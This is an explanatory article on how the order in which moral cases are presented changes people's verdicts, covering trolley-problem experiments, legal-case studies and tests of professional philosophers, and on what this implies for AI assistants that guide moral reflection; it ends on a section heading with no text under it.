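# Order effects on moral judgment and the sequencing of questions in AI-guided reflection

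## What is an order effect, and why must a guide to reflection choose an order?

An order effect in moral judgment is a difference in judgment that comes only from the order in which people consider the same cases, questions or arguments. Psychologists have reported such effects since at least the 1990s, mostly in experiments on the trolley problem, a family of imaginary cases in which someone can save several people by killing one. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found them in professional philosophers too. Order effects also matter for the design of AI systems that help people think through contested questions, because any such system has to ask its questions in some order.

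Suppose a woman talks with an AI system about whether it can be right to kill one person to save five. The system first describes a runaway vehicle that she could divert onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. She thinks diverting it is acceptable. The system then describes a footbridge from which she could push a man into the vehicle's path to save the five. She thinks that is plainly wrong, and she now has two verdicts that seem to need a principle to explain the difference. Now suppose the system describes the footbridge first. She condemns the push, and when the side track comes up, it seems similar to her, so she condemns that too and has no difference to explain. Both conversations contain the same cases in the same words. Her verdicts simplify a pattern that experimenters have found repeatedly.

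### The trolley cases and the Doctrine of the Double Effect

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, trace the runaway trolley case to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967 and the footbridge version to Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1976. Writers have since produced many variants, but three are enough to understand most of the evidence on order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used all three in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, replacing the trolley with a runaway boxcar.

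In Switch, a boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, also called Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Drop is a variant of Push in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the one person, who falls in front of the boxcar without anyone touching them.

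All three cases trade one life for five, but people rate them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked for ratings from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.7, Drop 4.5 and Push 5.3.

One well-known justification for treating the cases differently is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Thomas Aquinas gave the first known reasoning of this kind, in his discussion of killing in self-defence. In the trolley cases, the test is whether the rescue would still work if the one person were somewhere else. In Switch it would, because the boxcar would roll down an empty side track and the five would live, so the death contributes nothing to saving them. In Push and Drop the rescue would fail, because the person's body stops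 the boxcar. The doctrine therefore groups Push with Drop and separates both from Switch.

Someone who thinks only the number of deaths counts will reject the doctrine and rate all three cases the same. Someone else may agree that Push is worse than Switch, but for another reason, such as that killing with one's own hands is worse. Drop helps to separate these explanations because it matches Push on the means question, but what the agent physically does is closer to Switch. A person who cares only about the means question should therefore rate Drop as badly as Push. On average, people rated it less badly, which suggests that the doctrine alone does not explain their verdicts.

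### What counts as an order effect

The woman in the example judged two cases, one after the other. When the order of cases affects people's verdicts, Wiegmann and colleagues call this a between-scenarios order effect. They distinguish it from a within-scenario effect, which comes from the order of facts in a single case. For example, a description of Switch could mention the death on the side track before or after the five survivors, and readers might judge the action differently depending on which came first. Researchers have studied within-scenario effects in legal decisions and in children's moral reasoning, and have found both primacy effects, where early information weighs more, and recency effects, where late information does.

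Arguments have an order too. A guide might present the argument from numbers (five deaths are worse than one) before the argument that nobody may use a person as a tool, or the reverse, while the case and its facts stay the same. Findings about one kind of order may not carry over to the others, because an argument gives an explicit reason for a conclusion, whereas a case read earlier may influence a later verdict without giving any reason for it. Most of the trolley experiments are about the order of cases.

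A framing effect, unlike an order effect, is a difference in judgment caused by wording when the content stays the same. The standard example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in 1981. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving none. Other participants read about the same programs described by the number of deaths, so they read that 600 people would die under Program A. Across this problem and a matching one about a nuclear meltdown, 83% of respondents with graduate degrees outside philosophy chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people dying, and 43% did when they were described in terms of people being saved. For these figures, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used only the first problem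 of this type that each person saw, so an earlier one could not have affected the answer.

Framing and order can also act together. Each participant then answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and preferences on it were closer to an even split than among people who saw that wording first. An AI system that rephrases Push when presenting it a second time therefore changes both its wording and its position, and nobody could tell which of the two changed the user's answer.

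Finally, an order effect differs from random inconsistency. A person may rate Switch 3 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday for no identifiable reason. These changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out when researchers average over many people. An order effect shifts ratings in one direction, so it remains in the average. In a small sample, though, chance can easily produce a gap that looks like an order effect.

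### How researchers measure it

Researchers test for an order effect by randomly assigning people to two groups. One group judges case A and then case B (order AB), and the other judges B and then A (order BA). Researchers then compare the verdicts on A from people who saw it first with those from people who saw it second. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a reliable difference between these verdicts must come from A's position. Two groups are needed because a person who judged the cases in both orders would remember the first round during the second.

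The table gives invented average ratings on the 1 to 7 scale, where higher is worse.

| Case | Average rating when the case comes first | Average rating when the case comes second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Push | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

Each order supplies one cell in each row. The people who began with Switch rated it 3.0 and then rated Push 5.6, while those who began with Push rated it 5.4 and then rated Switch 4.2. The first group's jump from 3.0 to 5.6 mainly reflects a difference between the cases. The order effect is the difference between the two ratings in a row, which is 1.2 points for Switch and 0.2 for Push. The first-position rating serves as the baseline because no other case had yet come up. Wiegmann and colleagues also define their baseline as the judgment of a case in isolation.

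A gap of 1.2 points means more if people mostly agree than if their answers are all over the scale. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the invented data is 1.5 points, then for Switch

d = (4.2 − 3.0) / 1.5 = 0.8

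and for Push d is about 0.13. A common convention treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's real values were 0.62 for Switch, 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push. If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.62 would mean that about 73% of the people who saw Switch second judged it more harshly than the average person who saw it first.

A case is labile if people's verdict on it changes with what they considered before it, as with Switch, and stable if it doesn't. This is a matter of degree. Push is stable only compared with Switch, since its rating also moved a little.

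Averages do not show whether individual people treat the two cases alike, so researchers use the equivalence rating, which a person gives when she assigns both cases of a pair the same number. Schwitzgebel and Cushman separated participants who did this from those who rated Push or Drop worse than Switch, and left out the 2% who rated Switch worse. With this measure, it does not matter whether one person's 5 means what another person's 6 means. The measure also bears closely on the Doctrine of the Double Effect, according to which the cases are not equivalent. But it does not distinguish a person who rates both cases 2 from a person who rates both 6, although the first approves of killing one to save five and the second condemns it.

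The two measures are connected because when the labile case comes second, its rating moves towards that of the stable case, so more people can be expected to give both the same rating. In the table, the gap between the cases is 2.6 points for people who began with Switch and 1.2 for people who began with Push.

Neither measure shows what would have happened to a particular person under the other order. An average shift of 1.2 points could come from everybody moving a little or from a minority moving a lot. The woman in the example can't have the conversation for the first time again, so any claim that she would have reached a different conclusion has to be based on other people's results.

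### Why a guide cannot do without an order

Many philosophers think moral reflection should aim at reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together. John Rawls and Norman Daniels developed the idea in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with judgments she is fairly confident of and looks for principles that would account for them. When judgments and principles clash, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, and she repeats this until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the starting judgments can be at any level of generality, not just about particular cases. The woman who accepts Switch and rejects Push might adopt the Doctrine of the Double Effect to make her verdicts fit. If she rejects both actions, her verdicts are already consistent without it. The method, as generally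 described, does not specify which case she should consider first.

A reflection assistant is an AI system that helps a person work out their own moral view by asking questions and presenting cases and arguments. Lara and Deckers (2020) describe such a system in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. The user proposes an answer to a moral problem, and the machine points out factual claims that the evidence contradicts, asks what unclear terms mean, looks for logical faults, and mentions the main theoretical positions on the issue. They contrast this with proposals in which the user ranks her values once and the machine works out what she should do. They think this leaves her too passive and gives her little reason to question those values. In their system, the user always starts the exchange and makes the final decision, and the designers must keep the machine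 from favouring particular values or ethical theories.

These safeguards are sensible, but none of them settles the order. Throughout the conversation, the machine has to choose what to bring up next, even if it has no moral preferences. Lara and Deckers describe an older teaching program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who insisted on his right to stop treatment. The program showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, asked users from time to time whether to grant his wish, and then offered further information and perspectives. Someone had to choose whether users would hear from Cowart or his doctor first.

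With a chatbot, the choice of order is harder to see because it is spread over many turns. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant on questions of public policy. They told the model to take up one relevant aspect at a time, to stay responsive to the user, and not to raise a series of objections across turns, which might make users feel under attack. These instructions limit the possible orders, but the model still chooses among them as it goes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives its chatbot a more definite procedure, a loop in which it establishes a shared understanding of an event, offers small discussion topics, and sums up agreement and disagreement before the next round. The chatbot still has to pick which topic to offer first.

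Even if a designer prints two cases side by side, most people will read one before the other. Letting the user choose the order, or leaving it to chance, changes who or what selects the order, but the user still goes through the material in some sequence.

Steering means influencing a person's conclusion through a choice of presentation, whether or not anyone intends the influence, so even a well-meaning assistant can steer. This is awkward for people who propose such assistants, because they don't want them to push users towards a view. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could improve people morally better than human teachers only if it strengthened their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves, instead of directly influencing what they do. An assistant could follow every rule about neutrality and still fall short of this if its users'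 conclusions depended on which case it mentioned first.

But a guide that has to choose an order does not necessarily steer the person. The order might shift her rating by a fraction of a point without changing her conclusion, or she might notice the shift and correct it as she keeps thinking. The shift might also be large enough to change which principle she accepts. The empirical question is whether the guide's choice of order decides her conclusion.

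## How much does the order of cases change people's moral verdicts?

The order of cases can determine whether most people approve or disapprove in Switch, but it usually makes almost no difference in Push. Psychologists found this difference in a series of mostly small experiments, several of which were about something else. Few of the participants had philosophical training.

### Switch after Push

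Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, ran one of the earliest experiments on order effects. They presented three sets of dilemmas, each in two orders, starting with the action they expected people to accept either most or least readily. People rated their agreement with each action from −5 to +5. The first set combined Switch with two medical cases. In one, someone saves five dying people by scanning a healthy person's brain, which kills that person. In the other, someone saves them by cutting out a healthy person's organs. Agreement with Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases. The ratings of the medical cases hardly changed.

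Those figures come from a reanalysis by Wiegmann and colleagues. Petrinovich and O'Neill had concluded, more cautiously, that order mattered in the set made up only of trolley cases and had no major effect in the other two. The accounts differ partly because the original test for the first set checked whether order changed the pattern of answers across the whole set, while the reanalysis compared the answers to each case in one order with those in the other. Testing each case separately is better at detecting a shift in a single case, but it also makes it more likely that a shift will appear by chance. Across the eleven cases in the three sets, the reanalysis found four reliable shifts, all in actions that people on average approved of. The shift for Switch in the first set was statistically the weakest of the four, and with only about 60 people it would not be convincing alone.

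Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) gave Switch and Push to 62 Italian law students. Wiegmann and colleagues report that 94% of those who saw Switch first found it morally acceptable, against 78% of those who had just read Push. Acceptance of Push was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Each group had about 30 students, so the 16-point gap for Switch amounts to about five people. The experiment matters mainly because others found the same effect.

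Lombrozo (2009) let people read both cases before they judged either, so everyone had the same information before giving a first verdict. *On the Robustness of Intuitions in the two best-known Trolley Dilemmas* (Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull, 2013) reports that the participants still found Switch less permissible when they judged it after Push, and that their ratings of Push did not depend on the order.

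Lombrozo was studying people's explicit moral commitments and did not discuss the order result further. Nichols and Mallon (2006) also found an order effect by accident, though it was marginal. People were somewhat more likely to say that an action like the one in Switch broke a rule if they had first read a case like Push. The philosopher Alastair Norcross (2008) noticed something similar in his classes. Most of his students say it is permissible to divert the trolley if he asks about that first, but many fewer do if he begins with a surgeon who kills a healthy person for organs. That people kept finding the effect without looking for it is some reason to trust it. But a researcher who reversed the order for routine reasons and found no difference would have had little reason to mention it, so the published cases may make the effect look more reliable than it is.

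### From Push to Switch in small steps

Wiegmann and colleagues then designed an experiment to measure the effect. Fifty people in Göttingen, with an average age of 23, read about a runaway train that threatens three railway workers. An employee called Karl can save them, but only by doing something that kills one other person. The five versions of what Karl could do ranged from Push to Switch, and each differed little from the next. Half the participants started with Push and half with Switch. They rated whether Karl should act from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely), with a midpoint of 3.5. Another 100 students had each rated a single version, which gave a baseline for all five.

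| Case | Rated alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave ratings fairly close to the baseline throughout. Starting with Push lowered the rating of every case except Push. The rating of Switch fell by 1.4 points (Cohen's d of about 0.95), which changed the majority verdict. The share of people who thought Karl should divert the train was 68% when Switch came first and 32% when it came last.

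Of the 25 people who started with Push, 20 disapproved of it, and only three of those 20 approved of Switch when they reached it. Of the 17 people who started by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved of Push when they reached it. Initial disapproval was therefore more likely to last through the series than initial approval. This is asymmetric transfer, in which one case changes people's verdicts on another, but the second has little or no effect on their verdicts on the first.

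Wiegmann and colleagues had expected order to affect ratings only for actions that people approve of in isolation. Trap did not quite fit, because its baseline was just below the midpoint and its rating still fell by more than a point. They concluded that a case does not have to be acceptable to be affected by order, as long as people find it less bad than the case before it.

They also suspected that the small steps between cases made the effect unusually strong. In earlier experiments without those steps, Push had lowered ratings of Switch but had not turned average approval into disapproval, perhaps because people could easily see the difference between the two cases when one directly followed the other. But two years later Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull found an equally large drop without any intermediate cases. They recruited 158 people online and excluded 27 who rushed, did not finish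 or failed a simple logic question, leaving 131. On the same 1 to 6 scale, Switch averaged 4.45 when it came first and 3.02 when it came straight after Push, while Push averaged 2.40 when it came first and 2.60 when it came second. The comparison with the small-step experiment is rough because the participants and descriptions differed, but small steps do not seem necessary to turn average approval into disapproval.

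This later experiment also let people revise their first rating after seeing the second case. People who had started with Push hardly changed their rating of it, but those who had started with Switch lowered their rating of Switch from 4.45 to 3.88. Seeing Push second therefore still affected the verdict on Switch, though by less than half as much as seeing it first. Even after everyone had judged both cases, people who had started with Switch rated Switch almost 0.9 points higher than people who had started with Push did.

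### The Loop case

Order can also affect verdicts on Loop, a case Judith Jarvis Thomson devised to question the Doctrine of the Double Effect. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five people, so the trolley would still kill them if the one person were not there to block it. That person's death is therefore a means of saving the five, as in Push, although the agent only diverts the trolley, as in Switch. Anyone who finds Loop as acceptable as Switch has a reason to doubt the doctrine.

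Liao, Wiegmann, Alexander and Vong studied this case in *Putting the trolley in order* (2012). Some people judged Loop after Switch, and others judged it after a case in which a button moves a platform, putting a bystander in front of the trolley. More people accepted Loop when it followed Switch, so whether Loop looks like a counterexample to the doctrine depends partly on the case before it. The comparison does not show whether Switch raised approval of Loop, the platform case lowered it, or both.

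The order of cases can also affect which considerations people think matter. Andow (2017) tested this in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, which reports three experiments with 320, 246 and 300 people in the UK. The main questions were whether saving five lives counts in favour of an action and whether causing one death counts against it. People can answer these without deciding whether the action is right. In the first experiment, 82% agreed that saving five lives counted in favour of diverting the trolley when Switch came first, and 69% agreed when it came after Push. The second experiment found no significant difference, though the answers leaned the same way. In the third, which had the clearest wording, the corresponding figures were 93% and 75%.

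In the third experiment, people who had read Push first were less likely to agree that the bystander's death counted against diverting the trolley (78%, versus 90%). If Push had only made people stricter about killing, they should have been at least as willing to count the death as a reason against. Andow worried throughout that some participants were actually answering whether the action was permissible, and this result may be another sign that they did not take the questions as he intended.

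### Which verdict is the robust one?

Broeders and colleagues (2011) held that verdicts on Push, not Switch, were easy to influence. They read brain-imaging research as showing that people hesitate over Push and decide quickly about Switch. They took the hesitation to be a conflict between two rules, "save lives" and "do not kill", and predicted that reminding people of one rule would change their verdict on Push. They reported three experiments that seemed to confirm this, using a story, a sliding puzzle and subliminal cues to bring the rules to mind.

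Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull disputed both the reasoning and the result. The imaging studies gave no evidence that people were slow to judge Push, and one reported that people judged it quickly. The difference in brain activity was between averages for two groups of dilemmas, and neither group included Switch.

The researchers then repeated the first experiment twice. Participants read a story about UN peacekeepers whose mandate rested on one rule or the other, wrote about what the rule meant to them, and then judged either Push or Switch. The first repeat was online and had 352 participants, 11 of whom the researchers excluded for guessing its purpose. The second was in a laboratory and had 172 participants after exclusions. In both, people were much more willing to act in Switch than in Push, as usual, but the story had no detectable effect on judgments of either case.

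These replications weaken the evidence that Push is easy to influence. The story did not affect Switch either, so the evidence that Switch is easy to influence comes from the order experiments instead. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle or the subliminal version, but they argued that subtler reminders were unlikely to work where an explicit story had failed. Wiegmann and Okan (2012) had also tried to make people more favourable to Push. In one experiment, they first had people justify their verdict on Switch, expecting reasons such as saving as many lives as possible. In another, they began with a choice between saving one person and saving three. Neither changed the ratings of Push.

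### Legal cases

In all of these experiments, when order changed a case's rating, the rating moved towards that of the case before it. Paul Troop and a co-author found movement in the opposite direction in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025). They ran five studies with 1,023 people, almost all of them laypeople, to test whether order affects legal decisions as it does moral ones. Courts follow earlier decisions, so an accident in the order of the first few cases could shape the law for later ones. Only the first three studies varied which cases people saw beforehand.

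In Study 1, 199 participants imagined they were judges in a civil case. A hospital patient wants to end his life on the premises so that his organs can save two people, and he and the hospital ask the court whether this would be lawful. In one version he has multiple sclerosis and in the other he has long-term depression. Participants said whether they would grant the application and rated its acceptability from 0 to 100. The multiple sclerosis case averaged 57.9 when it came first and 43.4 when it came after the depression case (d = 0.43), and the majority verdict changed from granting the application to refusing it. The depression case had low ratings in both positions, 32.8 and 27.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

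The 210 participants in Study 2 acted as jurors in a criminal case based on an English prosecution of 1884. Three sailors are starving in a lifeboat, and two of them survive by killing and eating the third. In the apprentice version, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice and do so while he sleeps. In the captain version, all three draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. The survivors say they acted out of necessity, and participants rated how reasonable that defence was. The captain version averaged 69.3 when it came first and 64.4 when it came second, which was not a reliable change. The apprentice version averaged 51.5 when it came first and 36.2 when it came second (d = 0.51). People judged the apprentice version more harshly after the captain version, which they judged more leniently, so its rating moved away from that of the earlier case.

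Study 3 repeated this result with 300 people. Of those who read only the apprentice version, 71% convicted, compared with 92% of those who had judged the captain version first. A third group read only the apprentice version, but with a prosecutor pointing out that drawing lots would have been fairer. In that group 75% convicted, which was not reliably more than the 71% who convicted without the prosecutor's argument.

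| Case | Decision | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis (Study 1) | Application granted | 62% | 39% |
| Depression (Study 1) | Application granted | 21% | 9% |
| Captain (Study 2) | Guilty | 37% | 48% |
| Apprentice (Study 2) | Guilty | 71% | 82% |
| Apprentice (Study 3) | Guilty | 71% | 92% |

The researchers describe these effects as asymmetric, with one labile and one stable case in each pair. This description fits the ratings better than the decisions. In Study 2, guilty verdicts rose by 10 or 11 percentage points in both cases, and neither rise was statistically significant. In every row of the table, people decided each case more harshly when it came second. Perhaps they simply become stricter once they have judged one case of this kind. If so, the apprentice version would be judged more harshly in second place whatever came before it. This probably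 isn't the full explanation, because ratings fell by about 15 points for the labile cases and only about 5 for the stable ones. A group that judged an unrelated case first would help settle the question, but none of the three studies included one.

The last two studies tested other ways to produce the harsher verdict on the apprentice version. In Study 4, 29 students judged it alone and 85 discussed it in small groups first. The conviction rate was 72% either way, although individuals mostly kept to their own group's verdict. This study does not show whether discussion would reduce an order effect, because nobody in it saw the cases in a different order. In Study 5, with 200 participants, the prosecutor told the story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving crew drew lots. With the story, 37% of people thought of a fairer way to choose the victim, compared with 9% without it, but the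 conviction rates were 68% and 63%, a difference well within chance.

Troop and his co-author also asked participants in Study 2 whether the first case had affected their response to the second. Most (61%) said it had not. The experiment cannot show which participants were right, but people's reports are probably a poor guide to whether order has influenced them.

### How far the results reach

The best-supported finding is a narrow one, that people rate Switch lower when they see Push first. This effect has been found in Italian, German and British samples, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that professional philosophers shifted no less than the comparison groups. The size of the drop is much less certain. Approval of Switch fell by 16 percentage points among the Italian law students and by 36 in the Göttingen series, and both samples were small. Two studies found that people moved away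 from an earlier verdict, but the same researchers ran both and used the same pair of lifeboat cases.

For many cases, order changes people's verdicts either not at all or too little for experiments of this size to detect. Most of these cases involve actions that people strongly condemn, such as pushing the man or cutting up a healthy patient, although verdicts on the captain version were also stable and people found it fairly acceptable. Whether a verdict shifts also depends on which case comes first. Verdicts on Switch shift when it follows Push, but there is no sign that they would shift after a case that people find harmless.

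No one in these experiments judged an everyday moral question, such as whether to break a promise or how much to give to charity. The trolley cases specify exactly what will happen and allow only two options, and in most of the experiments people had to rate each case before seeing the next. Wiegmann and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unusual, and that the similarity of their cases may have encouraged people to carry a verdict over from one case to the next. The legal cases are more realistic but still about life and death.

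Familiarity may also matter. In their laboratory replication, Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull excluded 41 of 220 people because they already knew the dilemmas. That makes sense for measuring first reactions, but people have usually already thought about everyday moral questions. A single preceding case may not shift the verdict of someone who has argued about eating meat for years, but it may influence her more on a question she has never considered, such as whether a hospital may accept organs from a patient who wants to die.

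## Are professional philosophers less affected?

Professional philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases depend on order about as much as other people's do. It is less clear whether order also affects the general principles they accept, because a 2012 study found such an effect but a 2015 study by the same researchers did not. If philosophical training protected people from order effects, a reflection assistant might protect its users by teaching them some of the same skills.

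### The expertise defence

Philosophers often test a moral theory against their intuitions, meaning their immediate reactions to imaginary cases. In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began surveying people about such cases. Almost all the respondents were lay people, and their answers depended on seemingly irrelevant factors, including the order of the cases. In *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?*, Weinberg and colleagues (2010) divide the resulting challenge to philosophy into three claims: lay people's intuitions vary with these factors, the philosophical facts do not, and philosophers' intuitions probably vary as lay people's do. The expertise defence is that the third claim is false because philosophers' training makes their judgments steadier.

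Supporters of the defence compare philosophy with mathematics. Ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series, but nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* credits this comparison to Kirk Ludwig. Supporters also argue that training teaches people to notice ambiguity and to see which details of a case matter. Weinberg and colleagues doubt this because experts in other fields improve through feedback, such as losing a chess game, and philosophers seldom get the right kind. For example, nobody can show a philosopher the correct answer to Push.

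Rini points out that the defence could mean two things. Philosophers might have better intuitions, so that order affects their reactions less. Or they might have ordinary intuitions but make better use of them, for instance by ignoring shaky reactions when they build a theory. Comparing verdicts on cases can show only whether philosophers' intuitions are better. To find out whether philosophers use their intuitions better, researchers also have to look at the principles they accept afterwards.

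### The 2012 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both possibilities in 2012. They compared philosophers with academics in other fields and with non-academics. They recruited most of the philosophers by asking department heads to forward an email. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group that rated Push and Switch the same.

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
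|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

In every group, more people gave the two cases the same rating when Push came first. The gap between the two orders was 15 points for non-academics, 19 for philosophers and 25 for ethicists. There were only 91 ethicists, so chance could easily explain why their gap was larger.

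The participants also judged cases about moral luck and about the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. In one moral luck pair, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. In a pair about doing harm, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer one. Philosophers were again about as sensitive to order as everyone else. Across all the cases, they were slightly more sensitive, but the difference was only marginally significant.

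After reading the same cases in different orders, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several was morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect of saving them. The researchers counted "worse" as endorsing the Doctrine of the Double Effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

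The gap grew when the researchers also took account of the order of the moral luck cases. Among philosophers who had seen both pairs in the order that made people more likely to treat the cases in each pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who had seen both pairs in the reverse order. Among ethics PhDs the figures were 62% and 29%.

These larger gaps are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Schwitzgebel and Cushman predicted that the order of the trolley cases would affect endorsement of the doctrine, but not that the order of the moral luck cases would. An unexpected result is more likely to be due to chance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

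Schwitzgebel's explanation was that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and they then rationalized those verdicts by choosing a principle that fitted them. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not seem to follow the order of the cases, perhaps because many of them saw no connection between an abstract question and stories they had read several pages earlier. If so, philosophical skill could extend the influence of order, because a shift in a person's verdicts can change her principles only if she is good at seeing how cases and principles fit together.

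Jeremy Pierce objected in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that looking for a principle to fit one's verdicts may be the right way to do ethics. People who seek reflective equilibrium do this regularly. Schwitzgebel replied that someone can arrive at a true principle by rationalizing and even defend it well. His complaint was that philosophers' endorsements depended on an influence they would not accept as a reason. The exchange does not settle whether philosophers were wrong to match principles to verdicts, but if the 2012 result is right, doing so would have carried the order effect from their verdicts into their theories.

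### The 2015 experiment

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to give philosophers every chance of resisting the effect, partly to answer criticisms they had seen in an early version from Rini. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialized in ethics. The researchers left out departments they had contacted for the earlier study.

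Every participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. The researchers kept the cases close to the famous ones so that a philosopher who read one could guess what sort of case would come next and prepare for it. The table combines philosophers and non-philosophers except in the last two rows.

| Measure | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average badness of Switch (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
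| Average badness of Push | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Average badness of Drop | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Push and Switch rated the same | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch rated the same | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair rated the same, ethics specialists | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair rated the same, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The rating of Switch moved by a full point (d = 0.62), from the good side of the neutral midpoint to slightly on the bad side. The average ratings provided no evidence that philosophers shifted less than other academics, and the sample was large enough that even a small difference would probably have been detected.

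The equivalence ratings are less clear. Philosophers as a whole showed a somewhat smaller order effect than non-philosophers on this measure, the reverse of the 2012 trend. The difference was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty is large enough that philosophers may have a real advantage. Specialists in ethics shifted by 30 points and other philosophers by 10, the opposite of what the expertise defence predicts. That difference also fell just short of significance, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so some were likely to look large by chance. The data do not support the idea that ethicists resist order effects better than other philosophers, nor do they show that ethicists are worse at it.

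Half the participants were told to reflect before answering. They were asked to think of arguments for and against the action, and to consider how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer. Their median times were 98 seconds for the first trolley case and 66 for the second, about twice the other half's 49 and 34.

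People given the reflection instructions rated Push and Drop as worse than the other half did, and only 39% gave both cases in their pair the same rating, compared with 54% without the instructions. They therefore seem to have taken the instructions seriously and seen more of a difference between the cases as a result, but the order effect was no smaller. The test was still a weak one, since a minute or two alone with a questionnaire is very different from a long conversation or a term of study.

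Near the end of the study, 77% of the philosophers said they already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, and 20% claimed expertise on these issues. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers. The tests within these smaller groups were less sensitive than the main comparison, so they could have missed a modest benefit of experience.

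### The effect on principles did not replicate

The 2015 study also asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, and this time the order of the trolley cases had no detectable effect on philosophers' answers. Support for the doctrine was 59% among those who saw Switch first and 62% among those who saw Push or Drop first, a small gap in the opposite direction from the one in 2012.

| Philosophers who endorsed the doctrine | Switch first | Push first (Push or Drop in 2015) |
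|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| 2015 | 59% | 62% |

The new result was also fairly precise. At the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, support was 6 points higher when Switch came first, compared with 16 points in 2012. Chance in the 2015 sample is therefore unlikely to explain the failure to replicate, at least if the true effect was as large as the first study suggested and the two studies tested the same thing.

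Professional philosophers may not have been less affected. In 2015, participants judged two problems about saving or losing lives in a disaster between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, which may have weakened the connection. They did not judge the moral luck cases or the cases about failing to prevent harm, and half received instructions to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman separately analyzed the 66 philosophers whose situation came closest to the original one. These philosophers had judged Push and Switch without the instructions and did not know of earlier research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems. In one order, 22 of 40 (55%) supported the doctrine, compared with 14 of 26 (54%) in the other. With so few people, the margin of error for the difference was about 25 percentage points either way, so this comparison could not rule out the original effect.

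In 2015, 58% of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push or Drop first, and 51% did after seeing Switch first. This was the reverse of what the researchers expected, and they had no explanation for it. They wrote that they had found the same thing in 2012, although Schwitzgebel said at the time that non-philosophers' answers were unrelated to order.

There was some evidence that cases can affect principles in other ways. The researchers also asked whether harming one person to help several others is worse when the harm is direct and face-to-face. The order of the cases did not change the answers, but among philosophers the choice of cases did. Of the philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said the more personal harm was morally better, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. An assistant might therefore influence a person's principles by its choice of cases, even if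 their order makes no difference.

The best-supported order effects in philosophers are on their verdicts about Switch and on whether they treat it like Push or Drop. An effect on their principles would matter more to someone trying to work out her moral view, because a principle applies to many further questions. But one study found that effect and a larger one by the same researchers did not, so citing only the 2012 figures would be a mistake.

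### Why didn't the philosophers just remember their answers?

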